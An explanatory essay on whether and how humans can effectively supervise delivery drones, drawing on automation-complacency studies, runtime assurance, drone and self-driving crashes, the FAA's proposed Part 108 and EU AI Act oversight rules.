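Training, test events and better alarms may help a pilot who has stopped watching a drone. If the pilot is watching but has only two seconds to act, the drone has to act by itself. Public trials of these remedies with delivery pilots are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from simulators and from changes that companies made after accidents.

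### Training with failures that pilots experience

Letting pilots experience a software failure seems to work much better than telling them that the software can fail, though telling them is easier. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid reported faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

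In the test afterwards, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight people out of ten and two out of 11.

The aid missed another fault later in the test, and this time the two groups did almost equally well. The first miss had apparently taught the warned students what the others had learned in training. The first time an aid misses a fault on a real delivery flight, the drone could crash, so it is better for pilots to experience their first miss in a simulator.

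The training did not help students reject wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. About a fifth of those students had looked at all the readings needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

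Pilots therefore probably need practice with both kinds of failure. In one exercise, a drone could drift off its route without an alarm, and in another, the software could recommend a landing site that turns out to be a playground.

It is not clear how long the benefit lasts, because the students took the test on the same day as the training. A pilot who has just seen the software miss two faults out of ten may also become too suspicious and start stopping drones that are flying normally. Some exercises should therefore include a manoeuvre that looks strange but is correct, where the right response is to leave the drone alone.

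### Giving some of the work back

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short period of manual work would restore people's attention. Participants flew a simulation for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes with the automation, every group was poor at noticing its failures. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures.

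The method worked whether the researchers gave the manual period to everyone or only to people who had performed below a set standard. The selective version would be cheaper for a delivery company, but the company would first have to measure how well each pilot was monitoring. The sessions ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so the experiment does not show how often a pilot on a long shift would need another.

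Delivery pilots often cannot switch to manual flying. A pilot who controls drones through a menu of commands could instead watch the traffic display and decide when a drone should manoeuvre, while the avoidance software stayed ready to act. If pilots did this for ten minutes in every 90 and could not supervise other drones during those ten minutes, the company would need about one extra pilot for every eight.

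Software could also adjust the amount of manual work continuously. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. But each adjustment transfers a task between the person and the software, and a transfer can go very badly, as the crash near Nogales shows.

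### Planting test events

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so screening software occasionally adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than passengers carry them, and they get feedback on the ones they miss.

A delivery control room could do the same by adding a simulated drone to the pilot's map and making it drift off course. If a pilot faces a real emergency about once every 50 shifts, as in the earlier example, one test per shift would make apparent emergencies about 50 times as common.

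The pilot might then assume that a real emergency was another test, since about 50 out of 51 events would be tests. To prevent this, the company would have to make the tests look real and require the same response to every event. It would also have to make sure that commands meant for a simulated drone never reached a real one.

A baggage screener can leave a bag on the conveyor while dealing with a test, but drones keep flying, so a real emergency could begin during a test. This risk is small if tests are short. If each test takes two minutes of an eight-hour shift, a real emergency would begin during a test about once in 12,000 shifts. The software could reduce the risk further by cancelling the test whenever a real alarm sounds.

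### Alarms that state their confidence

When nearly every alarm is false, pilots need a way to tell which ones deserve immediate attention. Alarms could show the software's confidence level, for example by separating "probable emergency" from "possible emergency."

In the earlier alarm example, pilots acted in 72% of emergencies with the less sensitive alarm. Suppose the company labels those alarms "probable" and adds weaker signals, labeled "possible," that cover another 15% of emergencies. If pilots act in half of those additional emergencies, they act in 79.5% of emergencies overall.

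The extra alarms take a lot of attention. In ten days, the weaker signals would produce about 540 false alarms. Pilots would investigate half of them, making about 600 checks for each additional emergency they acted on. At 30 seconds per check, that is five hours of work. The checks may be worthwhile on a quiet day, but not if they keep the pilot from a drone with a probable emergency. Pilots might also learn to ignore the "possible" alarms, which would return the figure to 72%.

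An alarm should also indicate how urgent the problem is, which the first warning in West Bridgford did not do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people adjust their monitoring to an alarm's reliability, so a company should test the wording and sounds of its alarms with its own pilots.

### Limiting the workload

Even an excellent alarm goes unanswered while the pilot is busy. In the earlier queue example, cutting the drones per pilot from 20 to 15 halved the average wait, but a company with 100 drones in the air would then need seven pilots instead of five.

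A fixed limit on drones per pilot does not limit the pilot's other work. Two pilots with 15 drones each may have very different workloads if one also answers customers' calls. Moving those calls to another employee may be cheaper than hiring another pilot, and it removes the kind of competing task that made complacency worse in experiments. Pausing launches when the queue grows also helps, but it delays deliveries on busy days.

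### Dividing the work by time

None of these changes can make a pilot fast enough to save a drone that is about to hit a wire. After an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Michigan, a reporter asked Airspace Link's Michael Healander what could prevent another such accident. According to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, he answered, "Probably more detection on the aircraft itself," and added that some locations are not mapped well enough. Better onboard detection would help in the last few seconds, and better maps could keep the drone away from the cable altogether.

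It makes sense for the drone to handle hazards that leave only seconds to respond, and for a person to handle those that leave minutes. The company should base the cutoff on its pilots' slow responses, not their average ones. For example, if 95% of responses take less than 20 seconds, the drone should handle any hazard that leaves less than 20 seconds, even if a typical pilot responds in five.

When a hazard leaves tens of seconds to react, both the pilot and the software can respond. If a helicopter approaches, the software could alert the pilot at once and start an avoidance manoeuvre itself if no command arrives in time. The pilot could still choose a better manoeuvre, but the drone would move out of the helicopter's path even if the pilot were distracted. However, the software will sometimes manoeuvre unnecessarily while the pilot is still deciding what to do.

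### Runtime assurance

If a drone is to act alone, someone has to show that its software will act correctly. This is hard for complex software, especially if it uses machine learning. Runtime assurance avoids some of this difficulty by adding a simpler monitor that takes over when the complex software behaves dangerously. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to work in the late 1990s on protecting a high-performance controller with a more dependable one.

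The standards organisation ASTM sets out a design for aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It works as follows:

1. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by testing whether the drone's reported position is consistent with its measured speed and direction.
2. A safety monitor compares the drone's behaviour with a trigger threshold. Designers set this threshold from the "predefined bounds," the limits that the drone must not exceed.
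3. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as holding or landing.
4. A switch disconnects the complex software and sends the recovery function's commands to the drone instead.
5. The monitor may return control when the complex software is behaving acceptably again.

Suppose the bound is a geofence and the drone is flying straight towards it at 60 knots. In the earlier example, the drone needed 159 metres to stop. If the monitor and switch take half a second, it travels another 15 metres, so the threshold must be at least 174 metres inside the fence. A pilot who took eight seconds would need 406 metres.

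Designers need strong evidence that the monitor and recovery function work. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that both must meet the assurance level that the complex software's job requires. In every condition in which the drone will fly, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the drone safe. If either is missing, designers must add it or prohibit flight in those conditions.

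A monitor also needs reliable data. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) specifies that the monitor should receive trusted inputs and warns against placing it inside the complex function it checks. If a false altitude reading reached both the flight software and the monitor, a drone could shut off its propellers in mid-air without triggering a recovery.

Designers also have to know what to monitor. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) argues that systems often fail without any programming mistake, because their requirements were incomplete or their assumptions about the environment stopped being true. The first drone in Tolleson seems to have been on its planned route when it reached the crane, so a monitor that only checked the route would have detected no problem. A monitor that checked for obstacles might have helped, if its sensors could detect the crane's boom.

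The recovery can itself cause damage, as when the MK30 descended onto a cart during a test of its contingent landing. A drone near the threshold might also switch repeatedly between controllers, a problem engineers call chattering.

ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function. Under the same coverage rule, a pilot cannot fill that role for a hazard that leaves two seconds to respond. A person can also replace the complex function, so that the monitor checks the pilot's commands. The monitor could, for instance, block an emergency landing on a motorway. This would reduce harmful pilot interventions, but a faulty monitor might block the only command that could save the drone.

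Some harmful commands look safe at first. A drone can hold its position safely for several minutes and then have too little battery to get home. Most runtime assurance focuses on immediate dangers such as collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which instead examines whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission within its remaining budget. A delivery drone could use a similar check to tell the pilot how long it can hold.

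### Holding the next launch

The second collision in Tolleson suggests a much simpler safeguard. If contact with a drone ends unexpectedly, software could stop every launch whose route passes near the drone's last position. A person would find out what had happened before releasing the other flights. The rule works even if the pilot is distracted or does not know a crane is there.

The hold should continue until the first drone reconnects and reports that it is safe, or until somebody has checked the route. A hold that expired after five minutes would not have saved the second drone, which left more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped.

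Such holds would probably delay few deliveries. Suppose a company makes 6,000 flights a day from 20 depots, each open for 12 hours, and unexpectedly loses contact on one flight in 1,000. It would have six holds a day. Even if each hold stopped every launch at the depot for ten minutes, the company would delay only about 25 flights, or 0.4% of the day's total.

Most of these holds would turn out to be unnecessary, and staff might start releasing them without checking. Requiring specific evidence before each release, such as a message from the missing drone or a new photograph of the route, would make this less likely. The rule also cannot prevent the first collision. Drones already in the air need separate commands to hold or change course.

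### What Amazon and Sky Elements changed

After the Tolleson collisions, Amazon announced "enhanced visual landscape inspections" for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. In its statement, Amazon gave the inspections as one example of its new processes and did not mention a launch hold.

More frequent inspections could have prevented both collisions. If Amazon had scanned every two and a half hours, the next scan would have been at about 9:28 a.m., after workers raised the crane and roughly 20 minutes before the first drone left. The crane should have been easy to see, since the weather record on NTSB Reports shows ten miles of visibility. But workers can raise a crane just after a scan, so inspections work best alongside reports from builders and sensors on the drone.

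Sky Elements made more extensive changes after the Orlando accident. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the company first proposed more time on site before a show, more pilot training, and an on-call system in which the chief pilot or a second in command verifies that the crew has completed every step. By September 2026, the company required two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, and independent verification of the show's settings, according to FOX 35 Orlando. It had also locked its flight settings and enlarged its safety zones.

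The second pilot helps more when their check is independent of the first pilot's. If each pilot misses a wrong setting 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if half of the misses happen because the screen misleads both pilots in the same way, both will miss it about 5% of the time. A second pilot who measured the show's position on the ground would therefore be more useful than one who looked at the same green indicators as the first.

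Sky Elements acknowledged that its crew had not followed its procedures in Orlando. Signed checklists may help, but a hurried crew can still sign them without checking. Locked settings and larger safety zones depend less on the crew's behaviour. A larger zone gives some protection even if nobody notices that the show is in the wrong place. However, if a locked central setting is wrong, it could affect every show and be harder for the local pilot to correct.

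### How many drills does an operator need?

An operator can test its pilots with unannounced drills, using the same simulated drones that keep them alert. For each drill, it should record whether the pilot noticed the problem, how long the pilot took to give the first effective command, and whether that command would have helped. It should count a missed event as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average response time.

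The full range of response times is more useful than the average because it shows how often pilots would respond in time to different hazards. Suppose pilots give the right command within 10 seconds in 70 of 100 drills, take 10 to 30 seconds in another 20, and never respond in the remaining 10. They would succeed in 70% of cases if they had 10 seconds to avoid a helicopter, and in 90% if they had a minute to correct a drone straying from its route.

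The number of drills depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a success rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, with 95% confidence, the approximate number is:

**n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²**

| True success rate | Drills for ±10 points | Drills for ±5 points | Drills for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

A company with 50 pilots that drills each of them once a week could complete 323 drills in about seven weeks. But the formula is valid only if the results are independent, and some pilots are consistently better than others. If the correlation between results from the same pilot is 0.1, the company needs about 820 drills for the same precision, which takes 16 or 17 weeks. Estimating an individual pilot's success rate of 30% to within ten points would take more than a year and a half at one drill a week.

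The company also needs separate results for each kind of hazard. If a pilot succeeds in 90% of storm drills and 10% of helicopter drills, an overall success rate of 50% is meaningful only if the two hazards are equally common. Some drills should take place during busy periods and involve several drones at once, since pilots will probably do worse then.

Drills with false alarms or harmless but unusual manoeuvres can show how often pilots intervene unnecessarily. The company can also review every real intervention. If the company made 6,000 flights a day and pilots intervened wrongly on one flight in 10,000, it would have about four such cases to review each week.

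The company would need much longer to learn how often those interventions cause harm. If none of 300 wrong interventions caused harm, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. At four cases a week, collecting 300 would take about 500 days. Simulated flights could produce them much sooner, but only if the simulator included the people, wires and traffic that make a wrong command dangerous.

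## Should the rules still require a person who can intervene?

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would end the requirement for a certificated pilot in drone delivery and might let some drones fly with nobody watching them (FAA, 2025). Companies would still need the agency's approval to fly beyond visual line of sight, but under one general set of rules instead of individual exemptions and waivers.

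The final rule had not appeared by 3 December 2026, when *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing it since 10 July. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. The FAA had missed the legal deadline for the proposal by almost 11 months, so the final rule could also be late. Its text may differ from the proposal.

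### A supervisor and perhaps a coordinator

Part 108 would split the remote pilot's job between two people. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the company's whole drone operation, and a flight coordinator would oversee particular flights and intervene if necessary. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists both positions as requirements for companies with an operating certificate, the approval for larger or riskier operations. Neither person would need a pilot certificate.

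The coordinator is less of a requirement than the fact sheet suggests. According to DroneXL (2025), which quotes the proposal at length, a company would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If a manufacturer decided that its drone did not need a coordinator, and the FAA agreed, the drone could fly with no human monitoring.

Amazon designs its own delivery drones, so it would write the manufacturer's manual that determines how many coordinators it has to employ. A company with 100 drones in the air would need five coordinators if each supervised 20 drones, and none if the manual did not require them. Amazon might still make the right decision, but the FAA would need to see the evidence behind it.

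It is also unclear how many drones one coordinator could supervise. The manufacturer would set a limit, according to DroneXL, while the FAA plans to evaluate multi-drone operations case by case. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* criticizes the draft for letting one person oversee a fleet in some situations but only one drone in others.

Without a coordinator, the operations supervisor still has final authority over every drone. That could preserve the fleet-wide stop, which is probably the most valuable override a person has. But the authority is useful only if the supervisor can be reached whenever drones are flying and has a working command.

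### Buttons without a joystick

Where there is a coordinator, Part 108 would limit the controls that person could use. Under an approach the FAA calls "simplified user interaction," it would prohibit designs that depend on manual control through a stick, throttle, pedals or a hobbyist's hand controller. It would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading.

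In its summary of the public comments, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected because this effectively rules out "pilot-in-the-loop" control. The FAA uses that phrase to mean flying by hand, which is narrower than the usual meaning of a human in the loop. A UPS pilot who must choose a manoeuvre to avoid a helicopter is in the loop for that task, but picks from a menu rather than flying by hand, and the FAA's description would not rule that out.

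Part 108 could even allow more commands than some pilots have now. The four UPS commands cannot steer a drone around a crane. A coordinator who could order a new heading might avoid the crane, but if hurried could also turn the drone towards something worse.

Drone U's *Part 108*, a list of suggested comments from a drone-training company, recommends that pilots or supervisors keep "manual override authority" in degraded conditions. A reasonable argument for this is that if a drone loses satellite navigation, the software may be unable to carry out Return, but a person with a good camera picture might be able to steer it to an empty field.

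However, that person would be steering over a delayed radio link, after months without practice and with no direct sense of the wind. Manual control also adds many ways to make a mistake. It seems sensible to let a manufacturer include manual control for a particular failure if tests with ordinary coordinators show that it helps. A general right to take the controls would be harder to justify, because coordinators would be using it when flying by hand is most difficult.

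### Why the FAA proposes no pilot certificate

Under Part 107, people often fly small drones by hand, and many are individuals who may not know the rules of the airspace, so the FAA requires them to pass a knowledge test. Under Part 108, software would do most of what a pilot does, so the FAA wants to move responsibility "from individuals to organizations" and make companies ensure that their staff are competent.

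In the passage that DroneXL quotes, the FAA also says that the industry has come to rely more on technology than on human intervention. This is true, but it is a weak argument for safety, because companies can rely on something that does not work, as happened with the kill switch at Goodwood.

A better argument for dropping the requirement is that engineers can test a drone's software far more thoroughly than anyone can test a coordinator's attention. They can run the same software through thousands of simulated failures and install each fix on every aircraft. An examiner who watches a coordinator handle three emergencies learns little about how that person will respond after six months without one.

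Part 108 would therefore rely mostly on evidence that the drone itself is safe. The manufacturer would test it against industry consensus standards and set its operating limits, and the FAA would accept the aircraft on that basis, without a traditional airworthiness certificate. Operators would need adequate communications coverage and a procedure for losing the link. Drones would also need to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their positions, and approved data services could help keep drones apart.

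Much would then depend on the quality of those standards. If the required tests don't include thin cables, a drone can pass them all and still fly into a cable over a customer's garden. Amazon's own review found no problem with the MK30s that hit the crane, so a system can evidently satisfy its designers and still miss a hazard.

The Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of 39 transport unions that includes the airline pilots' union ALPA, objects in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial Drones* (2025) to letting manufacturers or operators declare their own collision-avoidance equipment adequate. It wants the FAA to validate the equipment first. That demand is separate from whether coordinators should have certificates, and it is arguably more important, because if the drone replaces the pilot as the main safeguard, somebody other than the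 manufacturer should check it.

### Would a certificate produce a better coordinator?

The unions want remote pilots to meet training and certification standards equivalent to those for commercial pilots. They point out that many of a pilot's responsibilities remain when the pilot is on the ground.

Pilot Institute, a drone-training school, made a more modest suggestion, according to DroneXL (2025): coordinators should hold a Part 107 remote pilot certificate with an extra rating for autonomous BVLOS flights. The school compared coordinators with airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground and need a certificate and 200 hours of training. It warned that companies could otherwise develop minimal training programmes and employ badly prepared people.

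Most of those involved have a financial interest in whether a certificate is required. Pilot Institute sells courses, the unions represent certificated pilots, and delivery companies want cheaper staff. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence that a certificate would improve the rescue rate.

That evidence is thin. The Part 107 certificate requires a knowledge test but no skill test, so it would not show whether a coordinator can notice a failing drone. Experience alone does not help much either. The pilot in Orlando had flown about 300 shows, and researchers have found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

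The FAA and the unions disagreed over how much experience coordinators need. The FAA proposed requiring at least five hours of supervised operating experience on the make and model of drone within the previous 12 months. The unions called this too low and pointed to a 25-hour minimum in airline and charter operations. They also wanted the initial experience to come from an actual commercial flight, whereas the FAA would count training flights.

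Suppose a coordinator supervises 200 flights in an eight-hour shift and one flight in 10,000 has an emergency. A new coordinator would have about a 1% chance of seeing a real emergency in five hours and about a 6% chance in 25 hours. An hour of simulated failures would probably teach them more than 20 extra hours of successful deliveries, so the FAA's willingness to count training flights could be an advantage if the training includes such failures.

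The unions make a stronger case for checking coordinators after they qualify. They suggested something like the line checks airline pilots undergo during normal work. Unannounced drills would serve the same purpose and would show how coordinators respond when they do not expect a problem.

A certificate could also help before takeoff. A pilot who could lose an FAA certificate for flying recklessly may find it easier to refuse a manager who wants to launch. The company can still dismiss the pilot, but it cannot take away the certificate. This may be the best reason to want a certificate, since the clearest opportunities to prevent accidents often come before launch. A company could achieve some of the same effect by letting any employee delay a flight without penalty.

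Other countries have combined certificates with routine BVLOS flights. In a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Furchtgott-Roth urges the United States to catch up with places that already allow such flights. Her examples include Canada, which introduced new pilot and operator certifications for them in November 2025. She also cites Zipline's safety record in Africa. A good record is relevant, but if a company built it with people supervising the flights, it isn't evidence of how safe the flights would have been without them. In a document published by AOPA (2025), crewed-aviation groups asked the FAA to release the data on drone operations and incidents behind the proposal. That data would be more useful to both sides than Zipline's record.

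Vigilance research does count against one part of the proposal, its limits on working hours. According to DroneXL, operations staff could work up to 14 hours in a day and 50 in a week, with ten hours of rest before each duty period and one day off a week. In the laboratory, people begin to miss signals within half an hour, and the drone supervisors in the boredom experiment lost focus over only four hours. A company could assign a coordinator to watch screens for most of a 14-hour day and still be within the proposed limits, with or without a certificate.

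### The pilot in the other aircraft

The FAA's public file on the proposal lists more than a million comments. More than half of the original comments addressed right-of-way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The agency reopened comments until February 2026 on right-of-way and the related issue of devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The number of comments does not decide the outcome, since the FAA does not give extra weight to duplicates.

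The right-of-way proposal relies on a different person to intervene, the pilot of the crewed aircraft. A delivery drone would have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B, a radio system that many aircraft already carry, or an approved alternative. A crewed aircraft that broadcasts nothing would generally have to yield to the drone. The main exceptions are around airports and heliports, over the most densely populated areas, and in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports.

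The drone would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace. Elsewhere, if a crop-spraying plane without ADS-B met a delivery drone with the minimum equipment, the plane's pilot would have to see the drone and avoid it.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) doubts that pilots can spot drones. It cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled the chance of pilots seeing a small drone while flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance was well below 50% in every case, and below 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. An MK30 is much larger than a typical hobby drone, so it should be easier to see, but a pilot spraying a field from a few feet above the crop also has to watch other things.

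The FAA's reason for stricter requirements in Class B and C airspace is that low-flying traffic is most concentrated there. AOPA answers that spraying, inspection and emergency flights often operate elsewhere, and it wants drones to detect all aircraft in all airspace. This request is persuasive because a certificated coordinator would not solve the problem. A plane that the drone cannot detect would probably be missing from the coordinator's screen too, so the drone, or a radar that supports it, has to detect the plane before anybody on the ground can help.

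### Who takes the blame?

Part 107 makes the remote pilot "directly responsible" for the flight. Critics think such rules can be unfair when software does nearly all the flying. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it.

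One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because the system had sent the valve a command to close. The operators reasonably took this to mean that the valve was shut. They received much of the early blame, although the panel's signal was misleading.

The idea fits a delivery pilot well. Suppose a drone drifts off course and injures someone while its pilot is helping another drone. Investigators find that the pilot did not respond to an alert that appeared for 12 seconds. They could easily write "pilot failed to monitor the aircraft" and leave out the company's decisions about how many drones each pilot supervised and how many false alarms they saw.

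Part 108 could reduce this danger by making the company responsible. But the company would also have to record the name of everyone assigned to each flight. The fact sheet's list of flight records includes no commands or screen data, so after an accident the easiest fact to establish might be the coordinator's name. The operations supervisor, who has final authority over the whole fleet, could also take the blame for everyone else's decisions.

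The fact sheet's list of required reports has a similar gap. It includes unplanned landings, loss of control and damage above $500, but not holds or recalls that prevented an accident. UPS already has to report such interventions under its exemption. If Part 108 dropped that requirement, the FAA would lose some of the best evidence on whether coordinators are useful.

### The safety driver in Tempe

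On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report on the crash:

| Time before impact | Event |
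|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but delays braking |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The company deliberately added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and it relied on the driver to handle real emergencies in the meantime. But the system alerted the driver only at the end of the delay, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

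Vasquez could still have prevented the collision. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time and that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

The board also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system while its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and slowed the car to below 10 miles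 per hour in the other three.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

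The Vasquez case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez had much more control than that idea usually implies. She had one car to watch, a clear view of the road and a working brake. A driver who looks at a phone during a test of unproven software has done something wrong, and a rule that excused her entirely would weaken the incentive to pay attention.

The blame was divided unfairly. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although Uber had chosen to rely on one person's continuous attention, had given her almost no warning, and had removed two safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. Her conviction also did nothing to correct those choices. A more careful driver might have prevented this crash but would still have faced the same monotonous task.

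A delivery coordinator might have a stronger defence than Vasquez, since the coordinator may be monitoring 20 drones without a direct view of any of them. But prosecutors could find it easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company designed the job badly.

### Can a human requirement make things worse?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green took the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee software used in government decisions. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person in charge.

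Green proposed that an agency must first justify using the software at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

His examples come from government decisions, where people often disagree about what a fair answer would be. Delivery software is easier to test, because a drone that hits a house has clearly failed. But aviation has a similar problem, since the Airspeeder's kill switch did nothing except make a dangerous flight look acceptable.

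A good reply to Green is that a weak safeguard can still be worth having. The pilot in the earlier example rescued only three endangered flights in ten, but that is better than rescuing none. It would be a mistake, though, to let the company fly over a busier area as if the pilot rescued nine in ten.

Regulators can avoid that mistake without dropping the human requirement. They could require a person who can intervene, but leave rescues out of the safety assessment until the company has shown through drills how often its people succeed. Until then, the company would have to make the drone safe enough without human intervention. This keeps the useful part of Green's proposal, which is to require evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. His demand for public approval would be harder to apply, since few residents could judge a drill programme. They might still reasonably want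 a say in whether drones fly over their homes.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and decide not to follow that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe stop with a stop button or similar control.

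Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Makers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laws rarely include findings from psychology, and including this one makes it harder for a company to claim that it had never heard of the problem.

Awareness is a weak remedy, though. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who had received only a warning still missed the diagnostic aid's first omission. A company could comply with this part of the article by showing its staff a slide about automation bias, even if they still trusted the software too much afterwards. The Act goes somewhat further elsewhere by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

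The stop button is also harder to provide in the air than in a factory. A conveyor belt is usually safe once it halts, but a drone that stops in midair has to hover on a limited battery, and one that cuts its motors falls. Making a drone safe means finding somewhere to land, which the software generally has to do.

Article 14 does not apply directly to the software that flies a delivery drone. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's main aviation safety law, including unmanned aircraft. Instead, Article 108 of the Act (unrelated to the American Part 108) requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The Commission could therefore add something like Article 14 to drone law later, but it would not have to copy it.

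Some drone software may not count as AI under the Act. The definition probably excludes an autopilot that follows a fixed route using rules its programmers wrote, but probably covers an obstacle detector trained on millions of pictures.

The Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk in any industry. If a company used AI to score how closely its pilots watched their screens, Article 14 could apply directly to that AI but not to the software that flew the drone.

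### Deciding what the person is for

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, offer a more practical approach in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They describe a common mistake in which lawmakers see that software is bad at something, assume that people are good at it, and add a person. But people perform differently when they work with software than when they work alone. Lawmakers should therefore regulate the person and the software together, as they do to some extent with railways, nuclear plants and medical devices.

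Crootof and colleagues also ask lawmakers to decide what the person is supposed to do. The person may be there to correct errors, to keep a system working when it breaks down, to take responsibility, or to reassure the public. These jobs require different conditions, as the table shows for a flight coordinator.

| Purpose | What the coordinator would need |
|---|---|
| Correct one drone's mistake | A clear alert, enough time and few competing tasks |
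| Stop the whole fleet | One reliable command and authority to use it immediately |
| Deal with police, rescuers and residents | A working phone line and access to each drone's position |
| Take responsibility for an accident | Real control over whatever caused it |

The purposes of having a coordinator can conflict. A coordinator who is always available to residents by phone will be worse at noticing a drone that has stopped moving. And if the coordinator is there mainly to take the blame, the company has little reason to give that person better alarms.

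By this standard, Part 108 is vague. The FAA expects coordinators to intervene "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary," but that phrase covers everything from a sudden motor failure to a storm half an hour away. If a manufacturer had to list the hazards its coordinator was expected to handle and the time available for each, it would find it harder to rely on interventions that nobody could perform. The list would also help the FAA decide whether a drone could safely fly without a coordinator.

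One objection is that detailed rules soon become outdated. EASA made a similar point about the FAA's criteria for the MK27-2. Another objection is cost, since a small operator might struggle to pay for simulators and hundreds of drills.

The FAA could meet the first objection by requiring a result and letting each company choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require coordinators to give a suitable command within 30 seconds in at least 90% of unannounced drills for the hazards assigned to them. One company might achieve this with better alarms and another with fewer drones per person. Small operators that fly the same model could share a simulator and pool their results if their coordinators had similar workloads. A company that could not reach 90% for a hazard would have to let the drone handle it without a coordinator or stop flying where it occurs.
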